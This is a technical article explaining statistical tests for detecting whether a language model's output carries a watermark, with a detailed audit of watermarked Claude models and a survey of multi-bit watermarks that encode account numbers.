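The row variances have not changed, so σ̂ is still 0.85 and there are still four red cells. They are now in four different columns, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. With four red cells in five columns, at least one column always has a red cell and at least one has none, so a shuffle in which each red cell stayed red when moved would always give an S of at least 1. This grid therefore gives no evidence of a watermark.

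The column in the first grid points to a key because the keyed function uses only the last few tokens, so "3333" makes plums red after every verb. A model's own probabilities depend on the meaning of the sentence. Plums may well be more likely with picking than with choosing, but that affects a whole row, and step 4 removes it. There is no obvious reason for plums to be less likely after 3333 than after 4444, whatever the verb.

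Desyatirikov (2026) reports in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that the researchers' released code differs from their paper in two ways. One is that the code estimates σ̂ from the scatter down each column instead of along each row, which gives 0.29 in the first grid. A watermark shifts all the values in a column together, so it adds nothing to the scatter within that column. The paper's row-based estimate counts part of the watermark as noise, which raises the cutoff and makes the test less likely to detect a watermark.

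The code also calculates S differently. It takes the largest red or green count in any column, then subtracts the smallest red count or the smallest green count, whichever is larger. Suppose that with ten prefixes, some contexts are red in all ten rows and the rest are green in all ten. Under the paper's rule, each context has a count of 10, so S is 10 − 10 = 0. Under the code's rule, S is 10 − 0 = 10, which is a better result for a grid with such a strong pattern. An auditor should record which version produced a result.

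### SynthID-Text and the length of the context

In December 2024, Jovanović and colleagues applied all three tests to a model they had watermarked themselves with SynthID-Text. Only the red-green test detected the watermark, with a p-value close to 0. The test works because the tournament, like a green list, favours the same words for a given key and context. Gloaguen and colleagues report a version of the experiment on Google's small open model Gemma-7B, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs.

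SynthID-Text complicates this test with repeated-context masking, which switches the watermark off when a context has already been used. Suppose the watermark uses four tokens of context and the auditor writes five 3s before the fruit. The first four 3s are the context for the fifth, and the last four are the context for the fruit. These contexts are identical, so the software does not watermark the choice of fruit, which is what the auditor is testing. The run of digits must therefore be exactly as long as the context.

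Gloaguen and colleagues estimate the watermark's context length by putting different digits in front of a run of repeated digits, as in "13333" and "73333". While the run is shorter than the context, the first digit is inside the context and changes which fruit the watermark favours. The auditor lengthens the run until it fills the context and changing the first digit no longer affects the answers. This took about 5,000 additional queries for simple red-green schemes and 50,000 for a more complicated variant.

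Desyatirikov repeated the work on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a SynthID-Text context of four tokens. The red-green test detected the watermark with three or four digits but not with five. Three were enough because a space before the digits filled the fourth place in the context. The paper's rule for estimating the context length correctly gave 4, but the rule in the released code gave 5. An auditor who relied on the code would have used five digits and missed the watermark.

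A simpler approach is to run the whole test at each plausible length. Each extra run adds a chance of a false alarm, so an auditor who tries five lengths should require a p-value below 0.01 to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. The auditor should also measure length in tokens rather than digits, since some models group several digits into one token.

### Counting distinct responses

The second test is for the fixed-list watermark that Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed. A list of K numbers has only K starting places, so the test checks whether the same prompt produces fewer different responses than expected.

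The chance that a single query misses a particular starting place is 1 − 1/K, and the chance that all n queries miss it is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. Adding up the places that at least one query has used gives the expected number of distinct responses:

R(n) = K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

With K = 256 and n = 1,000, the formula gives about 251 distinct responses. An unmarked model would produce nearly 1,000 if the responses were long enough. With K = 2,048, the formula gives about 791, which is still clearly fewer.

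The auditor sends an open-ended prompt 1,000 times and cuts every response to the same length. Gloaguen and colleagues used the prompt "This is the story of" and kept 50 tokens of each response. After each query, the auditor records how many distinct responses have appeared so far. For an unmarked model, this count should run 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. A Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the numbers in one list tend to be larger than those in another, compares the observed counts with that sequence.

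Response length matters because even an unmarked model repeats itself in short answers. The researchers found that the number of repeats falls exponentially as responses get longer. At a temperature of 0.4, where output varies much less than usual, a little over 200 tokens was enough to remove them. The same counts can be used to estimate the length of the list, K. Across five models, the estimates ranged from 256 to 259 for a true K of 256, and from 1,831 to 2,107 for a true K of 2,048.

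A provider can weaken this test by switching the watermark off for a random fraction of tokens. If that fraction is 5%, a 50-token response has only an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of being fully watermarked, so exact repeats become much rarer. When the researchers tested this rate, the test still worked for K = 256 but failed for K = 2,048, with a p-value of 0.65.

### Making the watermark switch itself off

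The third test is for schemes that keep a record, or cache, of used contexts across queries. The cache is meant to prevent the kind of repetition that the red-green test needs. After the first query with a given context, the software samples every later answer for that context without the watermark. The red-green test failed on all three cached schemes in the study, but detected the same schemes when the researchers removed the cache.

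However, a cache also lets the auditor see the model with and without its watermark. The prompt tells the model to copy out a long random string and then pick one of two fruits. The auditor first looks for a pair that the model chooses about equally often. The test then has two phases:

- **With the context in the cache.** The auditor sends the prompt once and discards the answer, which puts the random string in the cache. The next 75 answers to the same prompt are unmarked.
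- **With the cache cleared.** The auditor sends the same prompt another 75 times, clearing the cache before each query, so that all 75 answers carry the watermark.

Suppose a model picks apples in 41 of the first 75 answers and in 64 of the second 75. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 1,000. The DiPmark watermark would produce a shift of this size at one of its usual settings. Another scheme in the study, δ-reweight, makes the choice predictable, so all of the second 75 answers would name the same fruit.

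The hardest step is clearing the cache. If all users share it, the auditor has to wait until the provider empties it. The researchers assumed that commercial providers do this every 1,000 seconds, so 75 waits take almost 21 hours. If each account has its own cache, the auditor can fill it with unrelated queries or use several accounts. SynthID-Text's cache usually covers only one response, so this test shows no difference between the phases.

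### How often the tests work

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models, which they watermarked with various schemes or left unmarked. The table shows the results for the five Llama and Mistral models, where a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detection. The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4o prices from November 2024.

| Test | Queries | Cost | Marked runs detected | Unmarked runs flagged |
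|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | about 9,000 | under $3 | 54–100% | 0–5% |
| Fixed list | 1,000 | $0.28 | 100% | 0% |
| Cached | 150 | $0.10 | 56–100% | 2–10% |

The low figures for the red-green test are exceptions, since its detection rate was at least 94% in 37 of the 40 combinations of five models and eight watermark settings. On another model, Qwen2-7B, it usually missed two of the eight settings. The cached test was weakest on Llama-2-13B, where it detected DiPmark in 56% of runs at one setting, though more queries would help. Each of these tests costs only two or three dollars, so an auditor can repeat it several times before reporting a result.

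More queries do not always help the red-green test. Desyatirikov used measured probabilities from Qwen2.5-3B to simulate audits of different sizes. With nine tournament rounds, three answers per cell (270 queries in total) were enough to detect SynthID-Text in all 30 trials. With two rounds, ten answers per cell were enough. With one round, the test succeeded in 7% of trials at 100 answers per cell and 13% at 1,000. Extra answers make each cell more precise, but the noise estimate σ̂ also includes real differences between prefixes, which extra answers do not reduce. A watermark that shifts the logits by less than about 1.96σ̂ therefore goes undetected however many queries the auditor sends.

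Grid size also matters. With only three prefixes and three contexts, detection fell to about two thirds of trials even with exact probabilities, because a grid that small has too few distinct arrangements for any result to look rare.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to hide watermarks from their own tests. Choosing among three keys at random for each response did not defeat the red-green test, because the three sets of preferences rarely cancel. Switching the watermark off for every second query did not defeat it either. A more promising variant of Aaronson's rule applied the watermark only when the preceding tokens had enough entropy. The test prompts make the model copy predictable text, so the watermark tended to stay off in the text the auditor examined. The variant also weakened the provider's keyed detector, but it weakened the presence test faster.

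### One method for several kinds of watermark

An auditor who does not know the scheme has to run all three tests. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a single method, Water-Probe, for both context-based and fixed-list watermarks. It uses two questions with similar answers, such as naming a country with a large population and naming one with a large area. Before answering, the model has to write a meaningless opening such as "D seven tiger". For a context-based watermark, this opening determines which countries the key favours.

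Suppose that the model's most frequent answers rank as follows:

| Question | After "D seven tiger" | After "K four cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Large population | China, India, Russia | India, Russia, China |
| Large area | China, Russia, India | Russia, India, China |

The two questions produce different rankings, but changing the opening shifts both in the same way. China drops two places, and India and Russia each rise by one. In an unmarked model, changing the opening should make no difference beyond chance, and chance would affect the two rankings differently.

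Water-Probe represents each change as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the lists. The similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction, as here, and averages about 0 for unrelated changes. The method then averages the similarity over many pairs of openings. Liu and colleagues used 50 openings and 10,000 answers, though 1,000 answers were enough for stable results.

A fixed-list watermark does not depend on the opening, so the second version of Water-Probe has the model generate the opening itself, made up of a random letter, a digit and one of four animals. When the list is short, only a few starting places in it lead to any given opening, so answers that follow the same opening mostly come from the same place in the list. This version needs at least 10,000 answers because there are 1,040 possible openings and each needs several.

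Across nine open models, the average similarity in the second version was 0.03 without a watermark, 0.32 with the basic red-green scheme and 0.81 with Aaronson's rule. The two fixed-list schemes scored 0.42 and 0.73. No unmarked model scored above 0.09, well below the scores of all four schemes. The researchers did not test SynthID-Text.

These similarities are more informative than the published z-scores, because Liu and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of each similarity from only three runs. When the three happen to agree closely, the z-score becomes enormous, and one is above 12,000. An auditor would do better to run the same prompts on several unmarked models and compare the similarities directly.

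Water-Probe can also detect a fixed-list watermark that the counting test misses. The usual form always picks the token with the highest keyed score. The variant that Liu and colleagues tested instead picks tokens at random, favoring those with higher scores, so the same starting place can produce many different responses. Water-Probe detected this variant at all nine temperatures tested, while the counting test failed at eight of them.

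Its main weakness is that the openings may carry meaning for the model. "Tiger" could make India a more likely answer to both questions, which would look like the effect of a key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unmarked models may score slightly above zero for this reason, and subtract 0.1 from the similarity before testing it. The digits and fruit in the red-green test could cause a similar problem.

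The researchers also designed a defence, Water-Bag, which pairs each key with an inverse that has exactly the opposite effect on the probabilities. The software picks one at random for each response, so the average bias is zero. A single pair reduced the similarity in the first version of Water-Probe from 0.42 to 0.05. The second version still scored 0.34, and four pairs lowered this to 0.16. Hiding the watermark this well made it less robust. On texts that another model had rewritten, the keyed detector's accuracy score fell from 0.84 to 0.70.

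### What each test assumes

Desyatirikov lists six assumptions behind the red-green test, shown in the first six rows below. Gloaguen and colleagues discuss the first five or build them into their model, but do not state the sixth.

| Test | Assumption | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green | The choice of fruit is open in each cell | The watermark has little to change, so the test can miss it |
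| Red-green | The digits cover the watermark's whole context | The bias depends on the prefix too, and the columns disappear |
| Red-green, for SynthID-Text | The run of digits is no longer than the context | Masking hides the watermark |
| Red-green | All queries use one key or a small pool of keys | The biases average out |
| Red-green | The unmarked model has no link between digits and fruit | False alarm |
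| Red-green | The software applies the watermark to the fruit | A marked model looks unmarked |
| Fixed list | An unmarked model rarely repeats a long response | False alarm |
| Fixed list | The starting place determines the whole response | Few repeats, so the test can miss the watermark |
| Cached | The auditor can clear the cache | Both phases look the same |
| Cached | The model stays the same between the phases | False alarm |
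| Water-Probe | The opening has no effect of its own on the answers | False alarm |
| Water-Probe | The same opening usually brings back the same key | The test misses the watermark |

An auditor can check some of these from the answers alone. For the first, the auditor should calculate the entropy within each cell, because the fruits can be balanced over the whole grid even if the answer never varies within a cell. For example, a model could always choose plums after "I ate" and cherries after "I took".

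The fifth assumption can fail after a small change in wording. Instead of writing out the number, Desyatirikov described it as a given digit repeated a certain number of times. The red-green test then falsely detected a watermark in the unmarked Qwen model (p = 0.0007), because naming the digit changed which fruit the model tended to choose. The original wording produced no false positive on the same model. The best protection against such false positives is a control, preferably an unmarked model from the same family.

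The sixth depends on software that the auditor cannot see. The fruit prompt already contains "3333". In the public version of SynthID-Text, the record of used contexts starts empty and does not include contexts from the prompt, so the watermark is active when the model chooses a fruit. A provider could as easily add the prompt's contexts to the record, which would turn the watermark off at that point in every answer.

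### Commercial models in 2024

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran their tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through the providers' APIs. The nine p-values ranged from 0.135 to 0.998, so the tests gave no evidence of a watermark. No provider had said that these models were watermarked, so the results could not show whether the tests would detect a watermark in commercial use.

The red-green test also found no watermark in the API version of Gemini 1.5. This was consistent with Google's statement that it watermarked text only in the Gemini app and website. Jovanović and colleagues did not test those versions, which were unsuitable for sending thousands of similar prompts.

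In November 2024, Liu and colleagues ran Water-Probe on five OpenAI and Google models and found similarities between −0.005 and 0.028. They call this strong evidence that the APIs had no watermark, but acknowledge that they could not check. The results are good evidence that the models had no strong watermark of a kind the team had tested, but much weaker evidence that they had no SynthID-Text watermark or scheme with many keys. A better trial of any presence test needs a commercial model that its provider says is watermarked. Desyatirikov had such a model when auditing Claude in September 2026.

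## What happened when a deployed model was tested

Desyatirikov audited Claude Fable 5.1 between 6 and 13 September 2026. Anthropic had released the model in late August and listed its text as watermarked. Desyatirikov used two older Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as controls because Anthropic did not yet list their text as watermarked. The audit used ordinary API requests and had no access to Anthropic's detector, so nobody could independently confirm that a given answer was watermarked.

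### Ten attempts that found nothing

The published red-green test, in which the model copies a phrase such as "I ate 3333" and adds a fruit, never detected a watermark on Fable. Desyatirikov tried ten configurations to rule out various reasons for a miss:

| Possible reason for a miss | What Desyatirikov changed |
|---|---|
| The digits do not fill the watermark's context | Runs of 6, 12 and 24 digits |
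| The keyed function works on whole words | Six groups of digits separated by spaces |
| The keyed function ignores digits | Nonsense words such as "zorp blen kwid tral" |
| Anthropic does not mark requests sent in batches | The same prompt, sent one request at a time |
| Anthropic does not mark short answers | A 150-word paragraph about bicycle gears before the fruit |
| The number already appears in the prompt | A description of the number instead of its digits |

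One configuration was useless because Fable answered "pears" 612 times out of 628. In the other nine configurations, the statistic S, which measures how well the odd cells line up in columns, never exceeded 2. With equally few answers, S was 9 or 10 for the open model Qwen2.5-3B watermarked with SynthID-Text.

Too little randomness in Fable's answers does not explain the result either. The answers had 0.6 to 0.95 bits of entropy per cell in the runs where Desyatirikov measured it, and the test detected Qwen's watermark in 93% of trials at only 0.26 bits. An auditor who stopped at this result could easily have accused Anthropic of not marking Fable's text.

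### How a copied number can hide the mark

Repeated-context masking is one possible explanation for the misses. The public SynthID-Text software leaves the prompt out of its record of used contexts. Desyatirikov changed only that detail on Qwen, by having the software first add every four-token sequence in the prompt to the record. The keys and the tournament stayed the same.

The software then treated the copied digits as a repeat and picked the fruit without the watermark, though it still applied the watermark wherever the model wrote something new. S fell from 9 to 1, the same score as for the unmarked model. Collecting more answers cannot help, because none of the fruit choices carry the watermark.

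Building its software this way lets a provider avoid marking a user's own text as AI-generated when the model merely copies it. Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025) found another reason in *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking*. People and language models both imitate the text they are responding to, including its watermark, which can cause false positives. Dathathri, the lead author of the SynthID-Text paper, is one of the co-authors. These reasons don't show that Anthropic records the prompt's contexts.

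### Rewritten prompts and their side effects

The obvious remedy is to keep the number out of the prompt, so that the model has to compose it. Desyatirikov compared three prompts on three versions of Qwen:

| Prompt | Published SynthID-Text | No watermark | SynthID-Text with prompt recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the number | Detected | Nothing found | Missed |
| Build the number from a description | Detected | False alarm | Detected |
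| Write two lines | Detected | Nothing found | Detected |

**Describing the number** means asking for, say, twelve copies of the digit 3. This caused the false alarm on unmarked Qwen mentioned earlier. Naming the digit made the choice of fruit vary twelve times as much from digit to digit as copying the number did. Using the paper's more cautious noise estimate removed the false alarm, but the test then detected neither watermarked version.

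**Writing two lines** lets the auditor measure masking. The model writes a number and a fruit on each line, and the auditor looks at the fruit on line two. In half of the requests, line two repeats the number from line one, so masking should switch the watermark off; in the other half, the number is new, so the watermark should be on. With Qwen's published watermark, the model wrote cherries in all ten answers when the number 7777 was a repeat and plums in all ten when it was new.

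On Claude, this comparison showed a large difference for Fable, but also for the unmarked Haiku (p = 0.001 for both). Neither model named the same fruit on both lines, and the instruction had already affected line one, before any context had repeated. Fable chose bananas there in 42% of answers when it had to write the same number twice, against 13% when the numbers differed. The instruction was changing how the models planned the whole answer, an effect that did not appear in the trial on Qwen. An auditor could avoid this by using the same prompt throughout, letting the model choose the digit on line one, and sorting the answers afterwards. Desyatirikov did not test this version.

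**Tokenization** caused a different problem. Qwen uses one token for each digit, but Anthropic's token counter suggests that Claude groups digits in threes and treats the spaces around the number as separate tokens. A run of H digits therefore covers ⌈H/3⌉ + 2 tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so twelve digits cover only six tokens. If the watermark used a single token of context, that token would be the same space before every fruit, and no column could stand out however long the number was.

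### The forty-digit test

The final prompt shows a forty-digit number with a space after every digit ("4 7 3 8 …") and asks the model to write the digits together. The compact number first appears in the answer, and the prompt does not single out any digit. By the formula above, it covers 16 tokens. Nine versions of the number differ only in the last digit, so the model has little difference in meaning to react to. The fruits were plums, limes, dates and kiwis, which had given the most varied answers in a pilot.

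Claude's choice of fruit depends strongly on the verb, so Desyatirikov also changed the shuffling, moving values around only within each row. Before collecting the answers, Desyatirikov wrote down four conditions for announcing a detection:

1. Fable's p-value is below 0.01.
2. Haiku's p-value, from the same day, is above 0.05.
3. The choice of fruit is varied enough in both grids.
4. Refusals do not concentrate on particular final digits.

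Desyatirikov added Sonnet 5 later as a second control. The results were:

| | Fable 5.1 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 4,965 | 5,850 | 2,304 |
| Requests refused | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| p-value, code's noise estimate (planned) | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| p-value, paper's noise estimate | 0.055 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The shift in the last row measures how much the final digit affects the model's answers. For each digit, we measure how far the share of answers naming the model's most common fruit differs from the usual share for each verb, and average these differences. The shift is the highest average minus the lowest. Fable named kiwis in 72% of its answers when the number ended in 2 and in 19% when it ended in 5. A shift of 0.57 means a gap of 57 percentage points after adjusting for the verbs.

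Fable's two p-values come from the same grid, with the same S of 4. Shuffling breaks up the columns, which raises the code's column-based noise estimate and therefore the cutoff. Fewer cells in the shuffled grids then count as odd, so an S of 4 looks rare. Shuffling doesn't change the paper's row-based estimate, so more of the shuffled grids reach 4.

S counts whole cells, so a difference of one or two cells can move the p-value from 0.0005 to 0.055. When Desyatirikov drew 100 smaller samples with equal numbers of answers per cell, the planned test gave a p-value below 0.01 in only 51 of them. The shift varied much less, staying between 0.50 and 0.66 in every sample. It is therefore better evidence than either p-value that the final digit affected Fable's choice, though it does not show why.

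### Why the planned decision was inconclusive

Fable met the first three conditions and failed the fourth. Its safety filter refused 3,875 of 8,840 requests, classifying these strings of digits as a cybersecurity risk. In the first round of requests, the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the final digit, far more variation than chance would produce.

Even without a watermark, uneven refusals could create a column. Suppose a model names kiwis in 50 of 100 answers, and a filter removes 38 of those 50. Kiwis then make up 12 of the remaining 62 answers, or 19%. If the filter did this only for numbers ending in 5, the auditor would see a strong preference tied to that digit.

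Several checks make this unlikely for Fable. The filter refused none of 2,304 requests that showed the same digits without spaces, so it was probably reacting to the prompt and not to the fruit. Refusal rates across the 90 cells had almost no correlation with the share of kiwis, and the shift was still 0.55 in the 73 cells with fewer than 30% refusals. But Desyatirikov had not planned to let such checks override the fourth condition, so reported the decision as inconclusive. That was right, because a decision rule doesn't constrain an auditor who can waive its conditions after seeing the data.

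Desyatirikov found a larger problem when testing the forty-digit prompt on Qwen3-8B, another open model. The prompt got around masking, since the version that recorded the prompt's contexts gave a shift of 0.86, the same as the published watermark. But the unmarked version gave 0.59, slightly more than Fable. Its preference grew with the length of the number, from 0.36 at four digits to 0.41 at eight. In five simulated audits of this unmarked model, the planned test gave a false alarm every time, with S between 3 and 6. The marked versions scored 7 to 9, so Fable's score of 4 falls in the unmarked model's range.

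Fable's result could therefore have come from a liking for certain fruits after certain digits. The two clean controls count against this, but they are different models and may not share Fable's habits. Follow-up tests did not settle the matter:

- **The same number without spaces.** The shift fell to 0.10, as it should if Claude's software records contexts from the prompt. Unmarked Qwen's shift also fell to 0.10 when it copied the number, so this is no help in telling a watermark from a preference.
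- **A different set of 39 leading digits.** The shift was still 0.51, but other final digits now favoured kiwis. A keyed function would produce this change, while a simple liking for kiwis after a final 2 would not. However, the filter refused 37% of the requests, and the planned test found nothing.

Desyatirikov also shortened the number to estimate how many tokens of context the watermark uses. If the shift comes from a watermark and the token boundaries are as inferred, it uses at most 14. Refusals at the intermediate lengths prevented a closer estimate.

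### The controls after Anthropic marked them

By 8 November, Anthropic's help page listed both controls as watermarked. Desyatirikov sent them the September prompts again, under a new plan that required a p-value below 0.01 and a shift of at least 0.3. Desyatirikov also ran exploratory tests on two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. None of the four models refused a request.

| Model | Marked | p-value (planned test) | Shift | Correlation with Fable's pattern |
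|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, September | No | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5, November | Yes | 0.016 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5, September | No | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5, November | Yes | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5, November | Yes | 0.0005 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5, November | Yes | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Sonnet 5 had acquired a shift almost as large as Fable's, and it favoured kiwis after many of the same digits. The next table shows how far the share of kiwis lay above or below its usual level, in percentage points:

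| Final digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | +23 | +27 | −27 | −7 | −30 | −22 | +16 | +9 | +10 |
| Sonnet 5, November | +20 | +8 | −24 | −21 | −27 | −5 | +21 | +16 | +12 |

Sonnet 5 developed the same pattern as Fable between September and November. A shared watermark key would produce this match, because these models appear to split the number into the same tokens. A preference Fable learned in training cannot explain the change in Sonnet 5, and neither can refusals, since there were none.

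The evidence still has gaps. Sonnet 5's p-value of 0.016 did not meet the planned threshold, so its formal result was also inconclusive. Anthropic may have changed something else about the model during those weeks. The model's faint September pattern already had a correlation of 0.53 with Fable's, although with only nine digits that could easily be chance.

The Haiku 4.5 result is harder to explain, since Anthropic lists the model as watermarked but the test found no sign of a watermark. The watermark may be too weak for this test, which also missed a one-round tournament watermark on Qwen. Haiku 4.5 copied the number exactly in only 46% of its answers, and a wrong digit near the end would change the context and weaken any pattern.

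Desyatirikov concludes that Fable's shift most plausibly comes from a watermark whose key the Claude models share. The September data alone would not support this conclusion, but the change in Sonnet 5 does. If the conclusion is correct, Anthropic was not using a new key for every request, though it could have used a small pool of keys. Testing whether different customers get different keys would require comparing accounts.

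### A procedure for other auditors

Desyatirikov ends with a checklist of eight points, most of which come from a mistake or surprise in the audit. They can be ordered by when an auditor would need them.

**Before sending the prompts**, set up the controls and write down the decision rule:

1. Run the exact prompt, sample size and scoring method on an open model with a known watermark. Testing the parts separately is not enough.
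2. Run them on the same open model without the watermark, to measure its own preferences.
3. Run them on an unmarked model from the same provider, if there is one. Only this control exposed the planning problem in the two-line prompt.
4. Save answers from any model that the provider plans to mark later. A comparison of the same model before and after is the best control of all.

**If the test finds nothing**, check whether it could have found the watermark:

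1. Measure the entropy within each cell, not over the whole grid.
2. Count the context in the model's tokens, including spaces.
3. Check whether the context appears in the prompt. If it does, the result says nothing about software that records the prompt.
4. Report what the test could have detected, for example "no sign of a watermark that uses two to six tokens of context, keeps the same key and ignores the prompt". "The model is unmarked" goes too far.

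**If the test finds a pattern**, look for other causes before calling it a watermark:

1. Compare its size with the unmarked controls. A small p-value is not enough, as unmarked Qwen3-8B showed.
2. Count refusals and unusable answers for each context. Haiku 5.5 rewrote its answer after the word "Wait" in about a third of its responses, and the scoring program had to discard them.
3. Check whether the wording tells the model which condition it is in.
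4. Look at the whole grid. In one of the follow-up tests on Fable, a single conspicuous string, 111, produced most of the shift.
5. Repeat the test with a new number and see whether the pattern changes.

Access to the provider's detector would show whether the answers carry a mark, but the comparisons would still be needed to determine whether the mark caused the pattern.

### Comparing answers with OpenAI's watermark on and off

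A before-and-after comparison was possible for Sonnet 5 only because Desyatirikov happened to test it in time. An auditor may be able to make one on demand with OpenAI's API option, since Rijo reports that the watermark is off by default. That would remove the problem that undermined the Fable result, because any bias toward kiwis after a final 2 would be present with the watermark on or off and so would not affect the difference between the two.

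Auditors have to make the comparison separately for each context, because a word that becomes more likely in one context may become less likely in the next. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical paper on its textGrain watermark, gave an example in an interview for 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", one key might raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and another might lower it to 30%. An auditor who only counted "warm" across many essays would probably see no difference.

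A suitable test would reuse the scoring from Desyatirikov's two-line experiment:

1. Write about 30 prompts that end in a choice between a few words. The model should compose the words before the choice itself, in case the software records the prompt.
2. Send each prompt 200 times with the watermark on and 200 times with it off, in random order over the same hours.
3. For each prompt, compare the word counts in the two settings with a chi-square test, which measures how far they differ. Add up the 30 results.
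4. Shuffle the "on" and "off" labels within each prompt 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a total at least as large as the original.
5. Split the "off" answers randomly into two groups and compare them in the same way. If they differ more than chance allows, something is wrong with the procedure.

In Li's example, the difference between 70% and 50% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 4.8 percentage points. The 20-point gap is more than four times that, so it would be clear from even one prompt. With 30 prompts, the test could detect a much weaker mark.

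A positive result would show that the setting changes word choice in a way that depends on the context, but not that the watermark is the only thing the setting changes, since marked requests may also run on different software.

The comparison cannot reveal a signal present in both settings. If OpenAI added an account number to every answer, the number would cancel out, just as a preference for kiwis does. The auditor should therefore also run the red-green test on each setting separately. If the test detects a pattern only when the watermark is on, the "off" answers probably contain no similar mark of comparable strength, but they could still contain a weaker mark or one that works differently.

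### Claude's sampling settings are a poor off switch

Changing the temperature might be another way to turn off the watermark on the six older models covered by Anthropic's warning about sampling settings, but it also changes the model's choices directly. If two fruits have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 84% and 16%. An auditor could mistake that 14-point change for the loss of a watermark.

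A tiny change to the temperature would reduce the problem. At 0.99, the same two fruits have probabilities of 70.2% and 29.8%, which no practical audit could tell apart from the original probabilities. If a model showed strong columns at the default temperature and none at 0.99, the columns would very likely come from a watermark that the software drops whenever a developer changes the setting, because such a small change would be very unlikely to eliminate the model's own preferences.

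If the columns remained, the auditor would learn little, because Anthropic writes only that these outputs "may not reliably" carry the mark. The mark might be present at 0.99 and absent at 0.5, or absent from only some responses. For the same reason, the auditor can't rely on answers at unusual settings as an unmarked control for measuring quality.

The method also cannot work on Fable 5.1, because developers cannot change these settings on that model. Haiku 4.5 is on Anthropic's list of six, but it showed no pattern even at the default settings, so there is nothing to switch off. Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are better candidates if the forty-digit test first finds a pattern in one of them.

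## Testing whether the mark differs between accounts

Desyatirikov compared models, not accounts, so the evidence that several Claude models share a watermark key does not show that different customers share one. If Anthropic gave each customer a personal key and used it on every model, one customer's tests would still show Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 favouring kiwis after the same digits, while another customer might find that both models favoured limes. Anyone who held all the keys could then tell which customer a text came from.

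Instead of giving each account its own key, a provider can use one key for everyone and encode an account number in the text with a multi-bit watermark.

### Writing an account number into word choices

The simplest multi-bit schemes extend the red-green list. The provider numbers its accounts in binary. At each token, the software uses the key and the context to split the vocabulary into two halves and pick one position in the account number. It favours the first half if the account has a 1 in that position, and the second if it has a 0. In the weather sentence, the first half might contain "overcast" and "damp", the second "grey" and "gloomy", and the position might be the 17th. Text generated for accounts with a 1 in 17th place would then use "overcast" more often than text for accounts with a 0. A detector with the key counts each token as a vote on one bit and takes the majority for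 each position.

A 200-token text has only about six tokens for each bit of a 32-bit number, and a single wrong bit points to somebody else's account. In *WeaveMark*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such errors using the open model LLaMA-3-8B. Without error correction, their detector read 96.7% of the bits correctly but got the whole number right in only 55.9% of texts. They then encoded the 32 bits as 64 using an error-correcting code, whose redundant bits let the detector repair mistakes. They also weighted each bit by its margin, so that a vote of 100 to 99 counted for much less than one of 100 to 0. With both changes, the detector got the whole number right in 89.8% of texts.

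A 32-bit number can distinguish 4.3 billion accounts, so about 150 words could be enough to identify any user of any chatbot. Editing the text makes identification harder. With 16-bit numbers, the detector recovered the correct number from 86.0% of texts after the researchers replaced a tenth of the tokens with synonyms, but from only 44.2% after they replaced a fifth.

Other groups report similar capacities. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) recover 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200 tokens by matching the bits they read to the nearest entry in a secret codebook. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) make every token carry information about every bit and test messages of up to 64 bits. All this work uses research models, and a commercial model whose output has less entropy would need longer texts to carry the same message.

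Text quality would not reveal the account number. Park and colleagues' software combines each bit with a keyed coin toss before using it, so each word keeps its original probability when averaged over keys. Marked summaries scored 30.48 on a measure of similarity to reference summaries, against 30.54 for unmarked ones. *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) also preserves the model's probabilities when it builds on a distortion-free watermark. A provider could therefore truthfully call a watermark distortion-free while using it to record which account requested the text.

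### Building a number from zero-bit marks

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) shows how to turn an existing zero-bit watermark into a multi-bit one. The provider creates two keys for each position in the account number, one for a 0 and one for a 1, which makes 62 keys for a 31-bit number. The software writes the response in blocks, each with enough entropy for a zero-bit detector to recognise the watermark. For each block, it picks a position at random and uses the key that matches the account's bit there. The detector tries all 62 keys and reconstructs the account number from those whose watermarks it finds.

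This takes a lot of text because some positions repeat before others appear. Covering all 31 positions takes about 125 blocks on average, and about 250 blocks for a 99% chance. If a block needed 135 tokens, the length at which a text with 60% green tokens typically reaches a 1% false-positive rate, 125 blocks would be about 17,000 tokens. The blocks can come from different responses, though, so a scammer's messages could together supply enough over time. A single block is still enough to show that the model wrote a text.

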